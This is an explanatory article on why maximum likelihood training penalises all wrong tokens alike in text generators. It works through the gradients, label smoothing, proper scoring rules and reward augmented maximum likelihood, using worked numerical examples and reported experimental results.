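# Equal penalties for wrong outputs in maximum likelihood training of text generators, and the proposed remedies

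## How likelihood training scores a wrong word

A text generator is a program that produces text from an input, such as a chatbot that answers questions, a system that translates German sentences into English, or one that describes pictures. Most text generators are neural networks, and they learn mainly from examples. Each example pairs an input with a reference, the text that counts as the right output. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the network to give the references the highest probability it can.

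Likelihood training scores a network solely by the probability it gives the reference. Any probability it gives to other words receives the same penalty, whether they are synonyms or nonsense. Some researchers have criticised this since at least 2016 and have proposed losses that penalise near misses less. Others reply that training on a large body of text already distinguishes small errors from serious ones, and some recent work makes the training signal sharper instead of softer. The disagreement is partly about what "the same" means here, which can be settled by the arithmetic of the loss.

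### The loss at one position

A language model, the network at the core of most text generators, works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

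In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut to four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

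During training the reference supplies the right answer at every position, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{ref}}$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.916 for 0.4 and 4.6 for 0.01. An optimiser changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers of large language models use this loss both in pretraining, on very large collections of text, and in instruction tuning, on sample instructions with suitable responses. A later stage trains on people's choices between pairs of responses and uses other methods.

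The loss can also be read as a comparison between two distributions. The one-hot target is the distribution with probability 1 on the reference token and 0 on every other token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model's distribution $p$ lies from a target $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The order matters, since swapping $q$ and $p$ generally gives a different number. When $q$ is one-hot, every term for a wrong token has a factor of zero and drops out. The reference's term leaves $\log(1/p_{\text{ref}})$, which is the loss above. The other tokens enter only through the fact that all the probabilities must add up to 1. (Over the whole of the data, minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out, and defenders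 of likelihood build on that.)

### Two models with the same loss

Suppose the text so far is "I am", the next word in the reference is "glad", and the vocabulary holds only "glad", "happy", "angry" and "galaxy". *EMO* (Ren, Wu and Zhu, 2023) uses "glad" and "happy" as its example of interchangeable words, and includes "galaxy" in its example of words that aren't. Model A gives "glad" a probability of 0.4, "happy" 0.5, and the other two words 0.05 each. Model B gives "glad" 0.4, "galaxy" 0.5, and the other two 0.05 each.

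Both models have a loss of −ln 0.4, or 0.916, even though a reader would hardly notice model A's most likely mistake and would be baffled by model B's. The loss is the same however the remaining 0.6 is divided among the three wrong tokens.

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts unseen text, has the same limitation. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the model gave the text a higher probability. On this token, both models have a perplexity of 2.5, the inverse of 0.4. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

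### The push on each token

The loss is a single number, but the optimiser acts on its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

$$L = -z_{\text{ref}} + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit $z_i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_i$. The first term contributes −1 for the reference and nothing for the rest. Hence

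$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{for the reference token} \\ p_i & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

The optimiser moves against the gradient, so a negative value raises a logit and a positive value lowers it.

| Token | Model A: probability | Model A: gradient | Model B: probability | Model B: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glad (reference) | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
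| happy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| angry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| galaxy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training therefore pushes wrong tokens down unequally, each in proportion to its current probability. It pushes model A away from "happy" ten times as hard as from "galaxy", and does the reverse to model B. If the optimiser could move model A's logits directly by one unit of the gradient, "glad" would rise from 0.40 to 0.65 and "happy" would fall from 0.50 to 0.27, while "angry" and "galaxy" would each fall only from 0.05 to 0.04.

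So the penalties are equal in the value of the loss but not in the correction. Ren and colleagues derive this same gradient to show that likelihood treats all wrong tokens as equally incorrect, but it shows only that one formula covers every wrong token and does not depend on meaning. They are right that, for a single example taken alone, the loss keeps falling until "glad" has all the probability and every other token, synonyms included, has none. A competent model resembles model A more than model B, so on any one example a good alternative is likely to be pushed down the most, though in another text "happy" may be the reference and be pushed up.

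The gradient on the logits also doesn't fully determine how probabilities change in a real network, because the optimiser changes weights that many tokens and contexts share. An update that makes one answer more likely may do the same for similar answers. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) tracked the probabilities of several kinds of answer while a pretrained model learned from correct answers only. Correct answers became more likely and text unrelated to the subject became less likely, but plausible wrong answers became only slightly less likely. In the table, by contrast, the strongest competitor loses most. Shared weights are a likely reason for the difference.

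### Soft targets and label smoothing

The loss compares the model with a target distribution, so an obvious change is to use a different target. A soft target gives some probability to tokens other than the reference. The loss becomes the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, and the gradient on each logit becomes $p_i - q_i$, so training stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen to the target value $q_i$.

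Label smoothing is the simplest soft target. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) proposed it for classifying images. It takes a small share $\epsilon$ of the probability away from the one-hot target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ options:

$$q_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \epsilon + \epsilon/K & \text{for the reference} \\ \epsilon/K & \text{for every other option} \end{cases}$$

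Smoothing was meant to reduce overconfidence. With a one-hot target, no finite set of logits reaches the minimum, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the right label's logit and the others widens. The concern in the paper was that a network which gives every training label full probability may fail on new images, and that very large gaps make it slow to adapt. With 1,000 image classes and $\epsilon = 0.1$, smoothing cut the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. In text generation the same formula applies at each token, with $K$ as the vocabulary size. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical value of $\epsilon$ there too.

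For the four-word vocabulary, $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives "glad" a target of 0.925 and each other word 0.025. The optimal gap between the logit for "glad" and the others is now finite, at about 3.6. The smoothed loss is 1.015 for both model A and model B, because "happy" and "galaxy" have the same target and exchanging their probabilities changes nothing. Label smoothing softens the target without grading the errors, so it is a useful comparison for any method said to gain from grading them.

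### Whole sentences

A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the ones before it. The loss for the sentence is therefore the sum of the token losses, and it too depends only on the probability of the reference. Suppose the reference is "I am glad to see you here today" and two models both give it a probability of 0.1. One model gives most of the remaining probability to the paraphrase "I am happy to see you here today", and the other gives most of it to a sentence about the age of the stars. Both models have the same loss, 2.303.

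The problem looks worse at this scale because there are so many alternatives. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³² strings of eight words, and the target puts all its probability on one of them, though several others may be just as good. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) starts from the observation that a source sentence typically has many "perfect" translations, which differ in word choice or word order.

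BLEU, the translation score which that paper introduced, does give partial credit. It counts the sequences of one, two, three and four words in an output that also occur in a reference. It clips the counts, so that an output cannot score by repeating a word more often than any single reference uses it: against "The cat is on the mat", an output of seven "the"s gets credit for two. If $m_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that match, then

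$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (m_1 m_2 m_3 m_4)^{1/4}$$

The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference and $e^{1 - r/c}$ otherwise, where $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the output and the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, though later papers usually multiply them by 100. Even good translations score well below the maximum. On about 500 sentences, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

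The "happy" sentence matches the "glad" sentence in 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 sequences of four. Its BLEU score is 0.59, while a sentence about the stars that shares no words with the reference scores 0. BLEU therefore separates two outputs that likelihood treats the same. But it measures only overlap in wording, so "I am galaxy to see you here today" also scores 0.59. Papineni and colleagues intended the score to be averaged over a whole test set and cautioned that it often differs from human judgement on single sentences.

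The complaint against likelihood training arose from the contrast between graded task scores and an ungraded loss. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, objected that under this loss "all negative outputs are equally wrong", however close they are to the reference, and proposed using the task's own score in training. Elbayad, Besacier and Verbeek (2018), in *Token-level and sequence-level loss smoothing for RNN language models*, thought this was probably acceptable for sorting images into a few broad categories but a problem for language, where the possible outputs are practically unlimited and many resemble each other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Gaussian Prior Objective for Language Generation*, named this equal treatment of incorrect predictions "negative diversity ignorance". Ren and colleagues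 later applied the term to single tokens.

### Exposure bias is a different problem

Papers that make this complaint often raise a second one. During training, the model predicts each token from the reference's preceding tokens, a practice usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). When the model generates text, it has no reference and must continue from its own output. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) defines exposure bias as this mismatch. The model is never trained on text containing its own errors, so the openings it must continue in use do not resemble those it learned from. Model B will write "I am galaxy" half the time, but training on the "glad" sentence has not taught it how to continue from there.

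Elbayad and colleagues list negative diversity ignorance and exposure bias as separate limitations of likelihood, and the two are also mathematically separate. Negative diversity ignorance concerns the target at a position, while exposure bias concerns the text before it. A model can therefore be trained on soft targets instead of one-hot targets and still be given only reference text as the preceding context.

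The loss can also favor a wrong word. Scheduled sampling starts training with only reference openings, then gradually replaces more of their tokens with the model's own predictions. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) points out that the loss still applies word by word against the original reference. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has already produced "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk". The model gets some exposure to its own output, but the one-hot target remains and here favors "I took a walk walk", which is worse than what the model had written.

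## The view that the data already grades the errors

Models A and B have the same loss on one example, but training uses many examples. Suppose "I am" occurs 100 times in the training data, followed by "glad" 60 times and "happy" 40 times. Over these 100 examples, model A's average loss is 0.827 and model B's is 1.748, because model B gives "happy" a probability of only 0.05. The loss contains no information about meaning, and the difference comes entirely from the 40 places where a writer chose "happy". Defenders of likelihood argue that a large body of text supplies the same kind of correction for every word.

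### Why the proportions come out right

On the logit of "happy", each of the 60 "glad" examples contributes a gradient of $p_{\text{happy}}$, and each of the 40 "happy" examples contributes $p_{\text{happy}} - 1$. The sum is

$$60\,p_{\text{happy}} + 40\,(p_{\text{happy}} - 1) = 100\,p_{\text{happy}} - 40$$

which is zero at 0.4. The same sum for "glad" is zero at 0.6. Every "glad" example still pushes "happy" down at that point, by 0.4, but every "happy" example pushes it up by 0.6, and the two totals of 24 cancel. "Galaxy" never gets a push upwards, so its probability falls towards zero.

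This holds for any distribution. If $q$ is the true distribution of the next token and $p$ the model's, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of $q$, a measure of how spread out it is, and the model can't change it. The second is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. They developed such rules to assess forecasters without giving them an incentive to report probabilities they don't believe. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the property carries over from tokens to whole texts, since a model that has every next-token distribution right also has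 the right distribution over texts.

The probability a word gets in this way reflects how often it follows the context, which is not the same as how close it is to the reference. If people write "I am angry" more often than "I am delighted", a perfectly trained model gives "angry" more probability after "I am", whatever the reference word is. In translation, the source sentence rules out most words that are common but wrong, so frequency and acceptability should agree fairly well.

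### Whether the other words should count

Log loss is also local, meaning it depends only on the probability of what occurred. This is the equal treatment that critics object to, and it is hard to give up. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) cites Bernardo's 1979 result that, with more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only proper local rule, apart from changes of scale and added constants. Locality is also practical because, as Shao and colleagues note, nobody could compute a score that needed the probability of every possible text.

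A scoring rule can depend on the probabilities of the wrong words without grading those words by how wrong they are. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the one-hot target, is 0.615 for both model A and model B. Douven points out in *Scoring in Context* that, for a given probability on the truth, this score is best when the remaining probability is spread evenly. A model that gave "happy", "angry" and "galaxy" 0.2 each would score 0.48, better than model A.

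Football forecasters have argued over scoring rules that penalize some errors more than others. A home win is closer to a draw than to an away win, so some forecasters use the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities in the order home win, draw, away win. For example, one forecast might give these outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, while another gives them 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25. If the home team wins, both forecasts have the same log loss, but the first has a ranked score of 0.18 and the second 0.22 (lower is better).

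Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, objects that a single result can't show which forecast was better. If the true chance of a home win is 0.9, a forecast of 0.9 is better than a forecast of certainty, even when the home team wins. Wheatcroft therefore judges a score by how soon it picks out the better forecaster over many matches. In two simulations, one using probabilities from bookmakers' odds, log loss identified perfect forecasts sooner than either the ranked score or the Brier score. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, adds that the ranked score for continuous quantities can reward a forecast for an outcome to which it gave no probability, if the outcome falls between two peaks, near the forecast's median. These arguments are about comparing forecasters and apply only partly to training, but they show that partial credit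 can hide a serious mistake.

Philosophers have asked whether a scoring rule can give partial credit and still reward honest probabilities. Douven considers a teacher who gives a student's possible grades of A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. If the student gets a C, the teacher seems closer to the truth than a colleague who swapped the probabilities of A and B, yet log loss is the same for both. Weighting each squared error by its distance from the truth would give partial credit, but it can also reward misreporting. Under one such weighting, the teacher would expect a better score by reporting 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306 instead of her actual probabilities. Douven proves that every rule of this form that gives more distant errors more weight has the same fault.

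Other proper scoring rules can value closeness to the truth. Schoenfield, in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, argues this against Oddie, who claimed that no proper measure can. *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* constructs strictly proper rules that do so for ordered outcomes, and McCutcheon, in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, proves that one exists for any finite set of options and any distances between them. For each pair of options, McCutcheon's construction computes the log loss with the pair treated as a single option. It then adds up these losses, with more weight on close pairs. With a weight of 0.9 for the pair "glad" and "happy" and 0.1 for every other pair, model A's loss is 0.53 and model B's is 1.08.

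A loss can therefore grade errors without changing which predictions are optimal. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, McCutcheon's rule and log loss would lead to the same predictions, so any advantage would have to come from how a limited model approaches them.

Shao and colleagues tested whether rules with the same optimum give equally good models in practice. They compared log loss with the Brier score and the spherical score, another strictly proper rule that isn't local, applying each token by token. Among translation and summarisation models trained from scratch, those using log loss learned fastest and ended best, though the training settings had been chosen for log loss. The other two rules did better for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. On English–German translation, BLEU rose from 27.6 to 28.0 with the Brier score and 28.1 with the spherical score.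 For the language model LLaMA-7B, using either rule in instruction tuning raised the average translation score by more than 3 points.

The choice of a proper scoring rule therefore matters for real models, which never reach the optimum that these rules share. But neither the Brier score nor the spherical score uses information about meaning, so their gains can't come from penalising synonyms less. Part of the effect may be regularisation. On ten smaller translation tasks, label smoothing alone raised average BLEU from 32.8 to 33.9, while fine-tuning the unsmoothed models with the Brier or spherical score raised it to 33.4 and 33.8 respectively.

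### One-hot examples as soft targets

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows explicitly how likelihood training averages over repeated contexts, where a context is the sequence of tokens before the one to predict. It groups the repeats so that each distinct context has one soft target, the share of its occurrences in which each token came next. After "She is excellent at her role as a", the data may contain "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" and "mother" in various proportions, but not "run". The target is sparse because most of the vocabulary never follows a given context.

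Summing the loss over examples with one-hot targets gives the same total as summing it over contexts with these soft targets. The lower limit of that total is the entropy of the observed next tokens. To reach it, a model must make the gap between the logits of any two tokens that follow a context equal the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, which is ln(60/40), or 0.405, for "glad" and "happy". It must also give zero probability to tokens that never follow the context, so their logits keep falling further behind during training, as they do with a one-hot target.

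In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) worked out how this affects a network's representations, the vectors it computes for contexts and stores for words. Their theory assumes that the network can give each context any vector, that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, and that training continues until the loss reaches its limit. Under these assumptions, the logits split into a finite part that encodes the frequencies and a part that grows without bound and depends only on which tokens follow each context, not on how often they do.

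Because the growing part eventually dominates, the vectors of contexts with the same set of next tokens come to point in the same direction, even if the frequencies of those tokens differ. The model can still recover the frequencies from the finite part. Words get similar vectors when they can follow many of the same contexts.

The results of small experiments matched the theory. Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 words. The vectors for "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" became closely aligned. Verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" ended up near each other, as did adjectives such as "clever", "fat" and "furry". *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis and finds that broader linguistic concepts appear as the principal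 components (the main directions of variation) of the table that records which words follow which contexts.

This is good evidence that one-hot targets can teach a network which words are used in similar ways. Such words aren't always interchangeable, though. A translator can't swap "clever" for "fat", even though both fit the same gaps in a sentence. The theory also describes the end point of training, and Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the leading models were not trained that far.

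### What a softer target costs

Suppose a trainer replaces each reference $y$ with a distribution $K(v \mid y)$, called a kernel, which keeps most of the probability on $y$ and gives the rest to other words $v$. The gradient on the logit of $v$ is then $p_v - K(v \mid y)$. Averaged over references that occur with true probabilities $q(y)$, it vanishes when the model's distribution equals

$$\tilde{q}(v) = \sum_y q(y)\, K(v \mid y)$$

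This is a blurred version of the true distribution. Because log loss is strictly proper, the model learns the blurred distribution as accurately as it would have learned the true one, and more data doesn't remove the blur. For label smoothing over $m$ options, Shao and colleagues give the blurred distribution as $(1-\epsilon)\,q_i + \epsilon/m$. The same formula applies to whole sentences when a task score supplies the kernel.

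The blur can still help when there is little data. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.9 for "glad" and 0.1 for "happy", and the kernel keeps 0.8 on the reference word and moves 0.2 to the other. Suppose also that the model fits its targets exactly and learns nothing from other contexts. The error is the sum of squared differences from the true probabilities, which is the Brier score's distance according to *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014).

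After one observation, a model trained on one-hot targets predicts the observed word with certainty. Its error is 0.02 if that word is "glad" and 1.62 if it is "happy", so the expected error is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. A model trained on softened targets gives the observed word a probability of 0.8 and the other word 0.2. Its error is 0.02 for "glad" and 0.98 for "happy", so the expected error is 0.116. With unlimited data, the one-hot model matches the true probabilities, while the softened model predicts 0.74 for "glad" and 0.26 for "happy", with an error of 2 × 0.16² ≈ 0.051.

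For $n$ observations, the expected error is $0.18/n$ without the kernel and $0.0512 + 0.0648/n$ with it. The constant is the bias the kernel adds, and the terms that shrink with $n$ are sampling variance.

| Times the context occurs | Expected error, one-hot targets | Expected error, softened targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.058 |
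| Unlimited | 0 | 0.051 |

In this example, softening helps with one or two observations and hurts with three or more. The break-even point depends on the kernel and the true distribution. If "glad" and "happy" were equally likely, softening would leave the optimum unchanged and help at every sample size.

The expected error also depends on which words receive the 0.2. If the kernel moved it to "galaxy" instead, the expected error after one observation would be 0.188, slightly worse than with no softening. If the kernel spread it over a vocabulary of 10,000 words, as label smoothing does, the error would be 0.148. Half of the gain from the well-chosen kernel therefore comes from making the model less certain, and the other half from moving the 0.2 to "happy", the plausible alternative.

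### Contexts that occur only once

The defense of likelihood depends on the lower rows of that table, but most long contexts belong in the first row. Zhao and colleagues also used a sample of 100 stories, with a vocabulary of 128 tokens and contexts of six tokens. Even with contexts this short, the entropy of the observed next token was only 0.31, equivalent to an even choice among about 1.4 tokens. A chatbot's context can run to thousands of tokens, and hardly any context of that length occurs twice.

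When a context occurs only once, its observed target is one-hot, and training loss is lowest when the model assigns the reference token a probability of 1. Thrampoulidis calls a data set in which every context has a single next token "essentially improbable" in practice. That is fair, since short contexts recur constantly, but the problem remains for long contexts.

In the theory of Zhao and colleagues, words get similar vectors because they follow the same contexts. If each context has only one next token, no two words share a context. In the fully symmetrical version of that case, all word vectors end up equally far apart, so "glad" is no closer to "happy" than to "galaxy".

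Real networks avoid this because they compute the vectors for all contexts with the same weights, so contexts with similar wording tend to get similar vectors. If one text has "glad" after "I am so" and another has "happy" after "I am really", the network learns from them almost as if they were two observations of one context. A single pass over the text also gives the network little opportunity to memorise each reference, and it does best by predicting what usually follows contexts of that kind. The defence of likelihood therefore depends on generalisation between contexts as well as on strict propriety.

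In *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026) give some theoretical support for this view. They describe training as compressing a table of next-token frequencies into the network's weights, which lets the network fill in sequences missing from the table. Under their assumptions, the prediction error becomes arbitrarily small as the context, the data and the precision of the approximation grow. However, their proof that a transformer can achieve this relies on a special training procedure from control theory, so it doesn't show that ordinary training does.

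### Tokens that are seldom the reference

Generalisation is hardest for rare tokens. A token that occurs ten times in a text of a million tokens gets ten pushes up and 999,990 pushes down. Most of the downward pushes are tiny, and on the logits they can balance the upward ones. But each downward push also moves the token's vector away from the vector of a context that may be unrelated to it.

Turumtaev (2025), in *Stop Jostling*, calls this marginalisation and illustrates it with the prompt "'Don't Worry Be Happy' by", whose correct continuation is the singer's first name, "Bobby". The example gives a model good reason to lower the probability of "Bob", since people often credit the song to Bob Marley. But likelihood training also pushes "cat" away, though the example contains no information about it. Turumtaev's remedy, thresholding, drops every token whose logit is more than a set margin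 below the reference token's, so those tokens get no gradient from the example.

The test used a small model with 800,000 parameters that predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. Turumtaev imitated a language with little training data by re-encoding the characters in a random 2% of sentences as 65 new symbols. For the 14 rarest of these, the pushes away from irrelevant contexts were larger on average than the useful updates.

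The best version of the method also stored each token's vector separately. Otherwise, the optimiser's running average of past gradients keeps moving vectors that have no new gradient. Accuracy on the imitation language rose from 0.31 to 0.49, close to the 0.52 that the ordinary model reached on the main language. The learned vectors also improved, and a character's nearest neighbour was now often its twin in the other language.

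| Model, on the imitation language | Accuracy | Perplexity | Perplexity at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.31 | 10.65 | 10.63 |
| Thresholding | 0.37 | 17.30 | 9.54 |
| Thresholding, separate vectors | 0.49 | 38.50 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary training, untied | 0.37 | 8.82 | 8.79 |
| Thresholding, untied | 0.38 | 16.43 | 9.14 |

According to the table, perplexity got much worse unless Turumtaev corrected it with temperature. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax, and values below 1 make the distribution more concentrated. Training also stops lowering a token's probability once it falls below the threshold, so many unlikely characters each keep a little probability, and together they take a good deal from the correct character.

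The other reservation is that much of the damage seems to come from combining likelihood with tied vectors, not from likelihood alone. The first three models are tied, so they use the same vector for a token when they read it and when they predict it, and a push on the predicted token also disturbs how the model reads that token. In the untied models, which keep two vectors for each token, thresholding gained almost nothing. The imitation language was also unusually favourable, since each of its characters had an exact twin to learn from, which no real language offers.

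Thresholding helps with rare words but not with near misses. It removes the penalty on "cat" but keeps it on "Bob", the wrong answer that a similarity-based loss might penalize less.

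## The view that a task score should grade whole sentences

Many tasks have a score that gives partial credit to near misses, as BLEU does for translation. Gradient descent can't optimise such a score directly, because the score changes in jumps when one word replaces another and so has no useful gradient. Norouzi and colleagues avoided this problem with reward augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), which keeps the likelihood loss but trains the model on altered copies of each reference, picking copies with better scores more often.

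### From a score to a target

Let the reward $r(y, y^*)$ be the score of an output $y$ against the reference $y^*$. RAML turns the rewards of all possible outputs into a target distribution:

$$q(y \mid y^*) = \frac{e^{r(y,\,y^*)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y',\,y^*)/\tau}}$$

This is a softmax with rewards in place of logits. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the reference and RAML becomes maximum likelihood training. At high temperatures, the target distribution is nearly uniform.

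With "I am glad to see you here today" as the reference and BLEU as the reward, the reference has a reward of 1, the version with "happy" 0.59 and the sentence about the stars 0. If these are the only possible outputs, their target probabilities at a temperature of 0.2 are 0.881, 0.113 and 0.006. Two models could both give the reference a probability of 0.1, while one gives the "happy" sentence 0.8 and the sentence about the stars 0.1, and the other does the reverse. The likelihood loss would be 2.30 for both, but RAML's loss, $-\sum_y q(y \mid y^*) \log p(y)$, would be 2.07 for the first and 2.29 for the second.

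There are too many possible sentences to compute this loss exactly, so RAML estimates it by sampling. Each time a training pair comes up, RAML draws an output from $q$, treats it as the reference and takes an ordinary likelihood step. On average, these steps follow the gradient of the full loss. RAML requires no changes to the network architecture or the loss code.

### The link with reinforcement learning

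Reinforcement learning is the more direct way to train on a score. The model writes outputs of its own, receives a reward for each, and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. One common version adds a bonus for entropy, $H(p)$, which keeps the model from settling on a single output:

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\sum_y p(y)\, r(y, y^*) - \tau H(p)$$

The reward equals $\tau \log q$ plus a constant, by the definition of $q$. Substituting this into the loss gives $\tau D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ plus a constant, whereas RAML's loss is $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ plus a constant. Both losses are lowest when $p$ equals $q$, but the two methods minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions.

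The direction affects how a limited model compromises. RAML's loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an output the target includes, so training pushes the model to cover everything in the target. The other direction has no such penalty, so a model can do well by concentrating on a few high-reward outputs.

It also determines where the samples come from, which gives RAML its main practical advantage. Reinforcement learning samples from the model, so text must be generated throughout training, from a distribution that changes with every step. An untrained model writes almost nothing that scores well, which makes the gradient estimates very noisy. According to Norouzi and colleagues, all earlier attempts to train text generators this way had to start from a model already trained by likelihood. RAML samples from $q$, which is fixed and doesn't involve the network, so a separate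 process can prepare the altered references while training runs, and training can start from random weights.

### Drawing the altered references

Sampling from $q$ is easy if the reward is minus the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sentences of equal length differ. Suppose the reference has $n$ words and the vocabulary $V$. There are $\binom{n}{d}$ ways to choose $d$ positions to change and $V-1$ possible replacements at each, and every resulting sentence has the weight $e^{-d/\tau}$. The probability of changing exactly $d$ words is therefore

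$$P(d) = \frac{\binom{n}{d}(V-1)^d e^{-d/\tau}}{\left(1 + (V-1)e^{-1/\tau}\right)^n}$$

where the denominator follows from the binomial theorem. The program draws $d$ from this distribution, picks $d$ positions at random and puts a random word in each. This is the same as changing each word independently with probability

$$c = \frac{(V-1)e^{-1/\tau}}{1 + (V-1)e^{-1/\tau}}$$

For a sentence of 10 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, the formula gives these values:

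| Temperature | Chance that a given word changes | Average number of changed words | Chance that the sentence stays intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.036 | 0.4 | 69% |
| 0.09 | 0.130 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 0.312 | 3.1 | 2% |
| 0.12 | 0.706 | 7.1 | below 0.001% |

The temperature $\tau$ is hard to set because the vocabulary is so large. Each additional word changed divides a sentence's weight by $e^{1/\tau}$ but allows 9,999 possible replacements. These effects balance at a temperature of about 0.109, where half the words change. A slightly lower temperature leaves the reference almost untouched, and a slightly higher one changes almost every word.

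Norouzi and colleagues report temperatures between 0.6 and 1, at which this formula would replace nearly every word. The script *raml_distributions.py*, adapted from code that Norouzi posted, resolves the discrepancy by assigning each change a penalty of $1 + \ln V$ instead of 1. With a vocabulary of 10,000, a temperature of 0.85 on that scale corresponds to 0.083 in the table. The rescaled formula also agrees with the paper on speech. At a temperature of 0.6, it leaves intact 61% of sequences of 20 sounds drawn from a set of 61, and the paper reports more than 60%.

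For speech, the program also inserted and deleted sounds. It sampled by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. There is no such simple count for BLEU. A program can instead use importance sampling, drawing sentences by Hamming distance and then weighting each one to correct for the difference between the Hamming and BLEU targets. Norouzi and colleagues left this for later work.

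### Results for speech and translation

The speech experiment used TIMIT, a collection of recordings of people reading English sentences, and measured the model's error rate in recognising speech sounds. The translation experiment used 36 million English–French sentence pairs from WMT'14, a standard benchmark. The error rates are averages over four training runs, and the BLEU scores are averages over about 70 evaluations late in training.

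| Training | Speech: error rate (%) | Translation: BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 22.18 | 36.50 |
| RAML, temperature 0.60 | 21.65 | not tested |
| RAML, 0.70 | 21.28 | not tested |
| RAML, 0.75 | 20.15 | 36.62 |
| RAML, 0.80 | 19.97 | 36.80 |
| RAML, 0.85 | 19.97 | 36.91 |
| RAML, 0.90 | 19.89 | 36.69 |
| RAML, 0.95 | 20.12 | 36.57 |
| RAML, 1.00 | 20.41 | not tested |

The large gain in speech came from training on heavily altered references. At a temperature of 0.9, almost every reference contained errors, often five to nine in a sequence of 20 sounds. Translation gained about 0.4 BLEU, and if that experiment used the same rescaling, its best temperature replaced only about 4% of the words. TIMIT, the speech data set, is far smaller than the translation data set, so the contrast fits the earlier calculation, in which softening helped most when there were few observations.

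### What the score grades

When Norouzi and colleagues submitted the paper to the NIPS machine-learning conference, one reviewer observed that random edits are a natural way to smooth targets even without a task score. The experiments hadn't shown that deriving the noise from a score worked better. Another reviewer objected that Norouzi and colleagues had in effect chosen the temperature on the test data. This objection matters less for speech, where a temperature of 0.9 was also best on separate development data, and all five temperatures in the translation experiment beat maximum likelihood training.

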